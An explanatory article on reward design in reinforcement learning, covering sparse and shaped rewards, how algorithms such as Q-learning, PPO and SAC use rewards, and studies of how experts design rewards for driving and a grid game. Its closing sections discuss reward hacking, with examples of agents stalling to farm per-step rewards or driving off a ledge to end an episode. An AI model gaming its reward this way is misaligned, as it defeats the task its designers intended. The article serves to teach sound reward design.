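# Shaped, sparse and learned rewards in reinforcement learning, and why their effects depend on the algorithm

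## What a reward is and what a learning algorithm does with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the approach to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

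The simplest reward a designer can choose marks only success, such as 1 when a robot presses the right button and 0 at every other step. Such a reward is called sparse because it is the same at almost every step. Sparse rewards are easy to write down but often hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches success by chance gets no signal. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which is meant to guide learning and not to measure the outcome, such as a small reward for every centimetre the gripper moves towards the button. This makes the reward dense: it varies at most steps, so it can distinguish good steps from bad ones before the outcome is known. Designers can also get a learned reward by fitting it to data, such as human judgements about which of two attempts looks better.

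Each of these choices can change the behaviour that training produces. The same change can help one learning algorithm and make another fail, in large part because the algorithms perform different arithmetic on the reward.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which describe the situation, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

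What the algorithm tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot needs three steps to reach its charging dock, with a reward of 1 for the last step and 0 for the others. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If the designer changes the reward for each of the first two steps to −0.1, the return drops to −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62.

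Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps and 0.5 to two. Formally, γ is part of the problem definition, but *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that people usually choose it to make learning workable, so it can equally count as a setting of the algorithm.

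Rewards add up over time, so the reward for a single step doesn't show how good that step was. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10, which is ten times a single immediate reward of 1.

The set-up rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward captures what people mean by goals. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

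### The task metric and the training reward

The reward an agent learns from can differ from the measure the designer uses to judge the result. The task metric is the designer's measure of finished behaviour, such as the share of attempts that succeed. The training reward is what the algorithm receives at each step while it learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) also separates the two, using an original reward to define the task and a second reward, written by a teacher, to train a learner that uses a specified algorithm.

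*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. The task metric itself can be too sparse to train on, for example when it only records whether a robot finished the job. The choice of reward can make a large difference. In one run from the same paper, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button, and all eight passed the automatic checks. The same algorithm then trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

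A low score like that can have two quite different causes. The training may have failed to find the best policy for the reward, or it may have found it and the policy was wrong. In the latter case the reward is misspecified: its best policy is not a best policy under the task metric. (Potential-based shaping, the subject of a later section, is a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy as it was.)

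### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, state the designer's problem formally, following a 2010 paper by Singh and others. The environment is fixed, and so is the set of rewards from which the designer may choose. A learning procedure A takes a reward R and returns a policy A(R). A function F, the task metric, takes a policy and returns a score, and the designer can consult F only by running the policy and seeing how it does. The problem is to find

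$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F(A(R)).$$

Because the formula includes A, the best choice of reward can depend on the algorithm. If A always found the best policy for whatever reward it received, the designer could use the task metric itself as the reward, and no other reward would do better, provided the metric can be expressed as a reward and discounting does not distort it. Real algorithms stop after a limited number of steps, explore unevenly and work with rough estimates. A good R is one that leads a particular imperfect A to a high score, and there is no general reason why it should do the same for another.

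Ma and colleagues say that whether a reward works depends on the algorithm, and even on the algorithm's settings. In their own comparisons, they tested every reward with one implementation of an algorithm called PPO, using settings that earlier developers had tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. The scores therefore apply to that implementation with those settings.

Booth and colleagues define a learning context as an algorithm together with its settings and the environment. They call a reward overfit to one context, or a few, if it beats some alternative reward there but loses to that same alternative across the wider range of contexts. The term "overfit" comes from supervised learning, where a model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the reward corresponds to the model, and the learning contexts correspond to the examples.

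Designers mostly approach the problem iteratively. They propose a reward, train a policy, look at how it behaves and revise the reward. Each iteration requires at least one full training run. How the policy behaves also depends on the choice of algorithm, which is easy to forget.

### What the algorithms do with the reward

Most algorithms estimate expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Every algorithm also has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, since otherwise it would have no way to correct mistakes about which actions are best.

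**Q-learning** keeps a table with an entry for each state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \eta \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right) + (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a)$$

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the entry. The update uses the reward from one step directly and estimates everything after that step from another entry in the table, which is called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a corridor of three squares with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, where only the exit gives a reward, of 1. The first episode raises the value of the final move to 1, the second raises the move before it to 0.9, and the third raises the first move to 0.81. The reward therefore affects earlier moves only gradually, and it has no effect until the agent first reaches the exit. The usual exploration method is ε-greedy, in which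 the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. In the tabular case, the estimates provably converge to the right values if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate.

A table is no use when the state is a camera image. The deep Q-network, **DQN**, puts a neural network with weights w in its place. It stores past steps in a replay buffer, draws random batches from the buffer, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

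$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a')$$

where w̄ is an older, frozen copy of the weights. Without the frozen copy the network would chase a target that shifts with each of its own updates. There is a further difficulty with the maximum. The highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, too high, so an action can look attractive through luck alone. Double DQN, or **DDQN**, splits the work between the two sets of weights, with the current network choosing the action and the frozen copy scoring it:

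$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar w}\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_w(s',a')\right)$$

In both versions the reward enters through the target, as in the table, and ε-greedy is again the standard way to explore. With a network, however, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge. The combination of bootstrapping, approximation by a network, and learning from data that another policy produced can make them diverge.

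**Policy gradient** methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The policy is a network with weights θ that outputs probabilities, and the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, plays a whole episode before it changes anything:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \gamma^t \left( G_t - b(s_t) \right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward enters through G_t, the complete return from step t onwards, with no bootstrapping. The baseline b(s), usually an estimate of V(s), reduces noise. Suppose two actions in a state bring returns of 10 and 11. Without a baseline, each update makes the action the agent tried more likely, and the better action gains an advantage only over many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the worse action is weighted by −0.5 and the better one by +0.5. The baseline adds no bias because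 the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so a term that depends only on the state averages to zero. The policy explores by sampling its actions, and it explores less as its probabilities concentrate on fewer actions.

**Actor-critic** methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function. In advantage actor-critic, **A2C**, the complete return gives way to a single reward plus the critic's estimate of the rest, so that the weight on each action becomes

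$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is less noisy than a full return, but it is biased as long as the critic is wrong. Generalised advantage estimation is a common compromise that blends the two with a parameter λ, using Adv_t = δ_t + γλ Adv_{t+1}. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic, and at λ = 1 it uses the real rewards all the way to the end. A2C explores by sampling from its policy. To stop the policy from settling too early, implementers commonly add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities.

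Proximal policy optimisation, **PPO**, takes the same advantages and limits what they can do. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left( \rho\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-c, 1+c)\,\mathrm{Adv} \right)$$

With c = 0.2, a good action stops gaining once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, however large its advantage. That lets PPO make several updates from each batch of episodes. The reward enters through the advantage and exploration works as in A2C. (GRPO, a variant used on language models, replaces the critic with a comparison among several sampled answers.)

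Soft actor-critic, **SAC**, differs from PPO in most respects. It learns from a replay buffer, like DQN, and it writes exploration into the objective. Its critic aims at

$$y = r + \gamma \left( \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar w_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s') \right)$$

where a′ is an action sampled from the current policy. The minimum over two networks guards against estimates that are too high. The last term pays the agent for staying unpredictable, at a price α, and the actor then shifts towards actions with a high Q, minus the same charge for predictability. So in SAC the reward competes with an entropy payment that it does not meet in plain Q-learning, and for a fixed α the size of the rewards decides how random the policy stays.

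### A running example: Hungry Thirsty

Researchers can test all this with little computation in Hungry Thirsty, a small game that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Booth and colleagues use a modified version on grids of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 squares. Food lies in one random corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. At each of 200 steps the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate at the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps at which the agent is not hungry.

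The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat. This is harder to find by accident than to describe. On the small grid the food is between three and nine steps from the water, depending on the corners and walls, so an agent that has just drunk and walks straight to the food arrives still able to eat with a probability of 0.9³, or 73 per cent, at best and 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, at worst. An untrained agent does not walk straight, so its chances are lower. Drinking also brings no reward by itself, although the agent cannot keep eating for long without it. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) identifies this as a difficulty for most existing methods of automatic reward design, which depend on the actions that are rewarded directly.

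Rewards in this game depend only on the agent's hunger and thirst, not its location, so each can be written as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The task metric is one such reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], though not every task metric can be written this way. The last column shows a shaped reward, the best that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a version of the game without a time limit.

| State | Entry | Task metric | Shaped reward |
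|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | b | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | c | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | d | 1 | 0.5 |

For example, an agent standing at the water, hungry and thirsty, might drink, walk three squares to the food without getting thirsty again, and eat twice. It passes through seven states: one hungry and thirsty, then four hungry only, then two neither. This sequence adds 2 to the task metric. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1.12 under [0, 0, 1, 1] and 0.48 under the shaped reward. Comparing these two returns tells us little, because an algorithm only compares behaviours under one reward. The rewards differ in their timing. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the agent receives nothing until it has eaten, while under the shaped reward, drinking increases its reward at the next step, four steps before eating does.

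## How people choose and tune rewards by hand

Most designers begin with a list of things that seem to matter. For a self-driving car, the list might contain progress towards the destination, speed, collisions and distance from the middle of the lane. The designer writes a formula for each item, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results to get one number per step. Revising the reward after each training run mostly means adjusting the weights. If the car drives too slowly, the designer gives speed a larger weight, and if the faster car hits things, raises the penalty for collisions. The designer keeps adjusting until the behaviour looks right.

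Trial-and-error reward design is the norm. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 22 said they had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and obtained the researchers' accounts of how they had designed the reward for eight of them. In all eight cases, the researchers had tuned a weighted sum by hand until the policy was satisfactory. Both samples are small, and Knox also co-wrote the survey of experts, but the answers are close to unanimous.

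The weighted sum causes difficulties before training starts. Its terms come in different units, and there is no agreed way to convert between, for example, minutes saved and damage to the car. Even a single term can fail to measure what people want. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, consider a term that gives credit for the share of the route the car has completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would average 0.5 on this term, and so would one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the authors would rather use the second.

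After watching a policy, a designer may adjust the reward for two purposes. Sometimes the policy's behaviour shows that the reward leaves out something important to the designer, such as passengers' comfort, so the designer adds it. At other times the reward already describes the task well but the algorithm learns from it slowly, so the designer changes it to speed up training. Knox and colleagues accept changes that correct the description of the task, and they accept tuning a shaping reward if the designer keeps it separate from the reward that defines the task. Designers who use a single reward for both purposes may not notice when a change that speeds up learning also changes the task, and they may overfit the reward to the algorithm they used for tuning.

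### Eight checks on published driving rewards

The 19 driving papers include every one that Knox and colleagues found in leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving. They tried to reconstruct the full reward for ten of these papers, usually with the authors' help. They also proposed eight sanity checks for rewards in any task. A reward that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

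| Check | What the designer looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no assurance that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference ordering | Two drives that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that is acceptable under the reward but not to people | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk teenager |
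| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that increases its return | One mild case, in a racing game |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but have no term | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes to the reward that make an agent learn better | All 8 whose authors described their process |
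| 8. Incomplete description | A missing reward formula, discount factor, end condition or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

To test for a loophole, the designer takes a drive that contains the bad behaviour, imagines the same drive without it, and compares their returns. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Reward terms are redundant when, for example, one penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, so that the same dent is penalised twice.

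A description that omits the step length can hide how far ahead an agent looks. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates that for a driving agent with ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 90 per cent of its weight in 23 seconds. A reader who doesn't know the step length can't tell whether a crash half a minute away has much influence on what the car learns.

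The shaping terms in the 13 papers were mostly rules of thumb about good driving. They included penalties for leaving the middle of the lane, changing lanes and steering away from straight ahead, and a bonus for overtaking. Such rules can be wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, and Knox and colleagues considered two further papers arguable. One rewarded keeping to the right, which could be part of the task because some American states require it by law.

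Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 shaped rewards closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the reward for the task itself, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two reported that the car in the racing game took poor lines through the course because its reward favoured the middle of the track.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For the check on preference orderings, the designer picks two drives that everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. One of the rewards they tested came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for ending up entirely in the other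 lane. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the returns without discounting are:

$$G_{\text{crash}} = 500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501, \qquad G_{\text{parked}} = 0$$

A car that arrives safely scores 1,003, more than one that crashes. But even with a collision penalty of 500, a car that was certain to crash would score one point more by setting off than by staying where it is.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison failed it, including one for the racing game, where a crash harms nobody. The calculations rest on assumptions about speed and route length, which Knox and colleagues list. They expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall result.

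The two rewards that passed can still be too tolerant of crashes. To check this, the designer adds a third drive, a successful one, and finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the far side, with five steps per second. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit returns −1. Putting these numbers into the equation gives

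$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835$$

Driving therefore has the higher expected return as long as the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving and staying parked have equal expected returns at one collision every 110 metres. This figure depends on the time limit because a parked car loses 0.01 at every step. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. If a crossing still took four seconds there, staying parked would return −3, and the two returns would be equal at one collision every 47 metres.

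The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The practical argument for such lenient penalties is that an untrained car crashes often, so under a realistic penalty its best option is to stay parked, and it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level during training. They also point out that a fixed penalty low enough for a beginner will be too low once the car has improved.

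### Thirty experts and a simple game

Published rewards don't show how their designers were thinking, so Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to design rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid game described earlier. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, but few were senior; 17 were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were, and participants whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

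The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two used just one. About half pointed to a specific error at least once before changing a reward. Others relied more on guesswork, such as the participant who said of one entry, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

Nearly all the participants (97 per cent) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign that experts shape rewards even when they don't need to. The participants had some reason to do it, since they had only an hour and shaped rewards let many algorithms learn this game faster. However, a designer who shapes a reward to save time still has to make sure it describes the right task, and many of these rewards did not.

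Booth and colleagues tested whether each participant's reward encoded the task by using value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the game. They ran it once with the participant's reward and once with the sparse reward, then compared how long the two agents went without hunger. Poor training could not explain a difference, because neither agent had to learn by trial and error. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. In the hardest layout, where they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 53 per cent failed to encode the task.

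The main cause was that participants tended to score states one at a time. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state.

Participant 25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, while being both was worst and got −1. Being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty, so those states got 0.3 and −0.35. In the order used earlier, the reward is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

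In the worst layout on the 6 × 6 grid, the food is 16 steps from the water. The agent has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it reaches the food still able to eat with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. On the other trips, about four in five, it becomes thirsty on the way and gets −1 at every step until it drinks again.

Even a successful trip earns less reward than the agent could get by drinking for the same number of steps. The agent collects 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 on the way to the food. It can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which adds 10. Walking back thirsty and soon hungry subtracts about 16, so the whole trip totals roughly −1 over 42 steps. Drinking for those steps could have earned up to 42 × 0.3 = 12.6.

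Participant 25 probably worked on the smaller 4 × 4 grid, because Booth and colleagues switched to it after watching the first 12 people struggle. A successful nine-step trip, the longest on that grid, earns about 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, but drinking could still earn up to 8.4 in the same number of steps. The shaped reward from Singh, Lewis and Barto gives −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent gains nothing by staying at the water.

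Participant 23 recognized this danger, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the participant chose the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for exactly that state. This reward works when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy is again to stay hungry and not thirsty.

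These results come from one small game in which the researchers knew the task metric exactly. Designers of real systems usually have more than an hour to design a reward, but they often lack such a metric, which makes a wrong reward harder to detect.

### Aids for designers

Knox's slides state that there are no best practices for designing rewards yet, but they offer a rough procedure. The designer starts with the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure and looks for a return that is easy to interpret. For example, with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the time taken. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return without discounting is the probability of winning. If the reward has several terms, the designer adjusts their weights until the reward ranks outcomes in the same order as the designer would. Any shaping goes in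 a separate function, so that the designer can plot the shaped return and the task return during training and see whether one rises while the other falls.

#### A score for agreement with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of orderings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish, and says which is better. The reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. If P pairs agree and Q pairs disagree, the coefficient is

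$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward and Y₀ those that are tied only in the person's judgement. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed. The designer needs some recorded trajectories and a person's judgement of them, but does not have to train a new policy for each candidate reward.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The four options (success, the gamble, staying parked and a crash) make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

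The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a reward could score well overall and still be wrong about the pair that matters most. In this example, the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

The score also depends on which trajectories the person sees, because a set of similar trajectories can miss errors that affect other behavior. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

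The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers presented as a domain expert's but had generated from the task metric. With only this ranking, participants chose the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when a plot of the two rankings was added. With this help, they also reported a lower mental workload, about 1.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2. They were faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time needed to produce the ranking.

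Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft must land between two flags. One researcher played the domain expert and judged pairs of video clips. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents with SAC on each participant's final reward.

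Agents trained with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The lower average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, about what one near-perfect reward and four complete failures would produce. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30 per cent lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The coefficient therefore improved the results more than it reduced tuning. Because both groups could see the returns, the benefit seems to come from a single number that summarises them.

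#### Choosing the terms

A designer can use the coefficient to detect that a reward is wrong, but not to decide which terms it should contain. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing the terms, starting from a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls because it saves money. The designer then finds something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds and its cost in dollars.

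To remove redundant measures, the designer next draws a diagram of which measures cause which others and gives each measure a cost. A measure needs no separate term if the reward already covers all of its causes. An algorithm then finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything the designer wants to account for. This can prevent double counting, but it can conflict with Knox's own advice to reward outcomes rather than the means of achieving them, because a low-cost cause can replace the outcome. The reward may also omit any cause missing from the diagram.

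Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about imaginary trips. If the designer prefers a trip that takes ten minutes longer but costs five dollars less, that rules out every set of weights in which a dollar counts for less than two minutes. The method chooses each question so that the answer rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

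Shi and Knox also prove that the algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures for a given diagram. These guarantees assume that the diagram is correct, the reward is a weighted sum, and the answers are consistent. They report no experiments or user studies, so nobody has yet shown that people design better rewards with the framework.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a similar idea in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable reward terms. For pandemic rules, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two terms, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the terms' weights to those preferences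 without running the environment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the resulting rewards with ones that a language model had written directly, in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Their method's rewards matched a known correct reward more closely, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the correct reward often produced no better a match than giving it no description. The preferences in these tests came from the known reward or from a language model, so the results do not show how well the method works with people's own answers.

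## How a reward can change behaviour without anyone noticing

When a trained agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the learning, and the designer has to know which before changing either. Let F be the task metric, as before, and A(R) the policy that the algorithm finds with reward R. Let π_R be the best policy under R, and π_F the best policy under the task metric. The shortfall splits into two parts:

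$$F(\pi_F) - F(A(R)) = \left[F(\pi_F) - F(\pi_R)\right] + \left[F(\pi_R) - F(A(R))\right]$$

The first bracket on the right is the performance lost to a misspecified reward, and it is zero if the reward is right. The second is the performance lost to imperfect learning. Suppose the best possible policy succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts, the best policy under R in 70 per cent and the trained policy in 60 per cent. The reward then accounts for 25 points of the shortfall and the learning for 10, so an algorithm that optimised R perfectly would gain only 10 points.

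The learning term can also be negative. An agent that has not yet discovered the flaw in its reward might succeed 80 per cent of the time, and perfectly optimising that reward would lower its success rate to 70 per cent.

By this definition, a reward is misspecified even if its best policy falls only slightly short. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use a different criterion in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, calling a training reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Almost no reward meets this criterion, because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and with two different sets of weights, some change in those frequencies nearly always raises one sum and lowers the other. If the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, only a constant reward or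 a rescaled copy of the true one is unhackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects this standard as too restrictive and uses the performance of a reference policy as the threshold instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a training reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but its best policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. In the example above, a 70 per cent success rate means the reward is misspecified, but it is hackable only if the reference policy succeeds more than 70 per cent of the time.

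### Telling a bad reward from bad learning

In a small task, the designer can compute the best policy under the reward and score it on the task metric, as Booth and colleagues did for Hungry Thirsty. In a large task, where nobody can compute that policy, the designer can still take behaviour known to be good, such as a human demonstration, and calculate its return under the training reward.

If the trained policy has a lower training return than the demonstration, the algorithm has failed to find behaviour with a higher return, so learning is at least part of the problem. If the trained policy has a higher training return but does the task worse, the reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and a better optimiser won't help. Strictly, this proves that the reward is misspecified only if no good way of doing the task gets as high a return as the bad one.

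The comparison requires both numbers, but researchers often report only one. Knox and colleagues closely examined the shaped rewards in eight driving papers, and only three of those papers reported the return of the trained policies. Most compared policies on other measures, such as collisions, so readers can't tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing earned a higher return.

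A designer who watches only the training curve can miss a misspecified reward. The curve plots the training return, which goes up as the algorithm gets better at collecting the reward, whatever the reward measures. A shaping reward can make the problem harder to notice by speeding up early progress. Knox and colleagues warn that designers may see faster learning and not realise that they have lowered the upper limit on performance.

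After a million training steps, an agent might succeed 40 per cent of the time with a sparse reward and 65 per cent with a shaped one, so the designer keeps the shaped reward. After ten million steps, the agent would have reached 95 per cent with the sparse reward but levels off at 70 with the shaped one, and nobody runs the comparison. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer with the final reward than they did while choosing it. If so, they choose between rewards too early to see whether one will level off below another.

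### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same number to every reward can change the best policy if the agent has some control over how long the episode lasts. This effect is easy to miss because the added number doesn't favour any state or action.

An agent has 200 steps to reach a goal worth 10, which it can do in 10 steps. Without discounting, finishing earns 10 and stalling earns 0. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step, perhaps to encourage a robot to stay upright, finishing promptly earns 10 + 10 = 20, while stalling until the limit earns 200. An agent that observes the time step can earn 210 by waiting and reaching the goal on the last step. It would still succeed every time, so a designer who checked only the success rate would not notice the delay.

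Even a small constant is enough. With a constant reward of c per step, finishing promptly earns 10 + 10c and stalling earns 200c, so stalling earns more once c exceeds 10/190, or about 0.053.

Whether the agent should stall also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, finishing at once has a discounted return of 10.4 and stalling has 10.0, so the agent should still head for the goal. With γ = 0.99, finishing has a return of 18.7 and stalling has 86.6, so the agent should stall. People often choose the discount factor to suit the algorithm, and that choice can change which behaviour the same reward favours.

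A negative constant encourages the agent to hurry, which may be what the designer wants, but it can also encourage giving up. Suppose the agent can end the episode by driving off a ledge two steps away, with no penalty for the fall. At −2 per step, reaching the goal earns 10 − 20 = −10 and driving off the ledge earns −4, so the agent gets a higher return by driving off the ledge.

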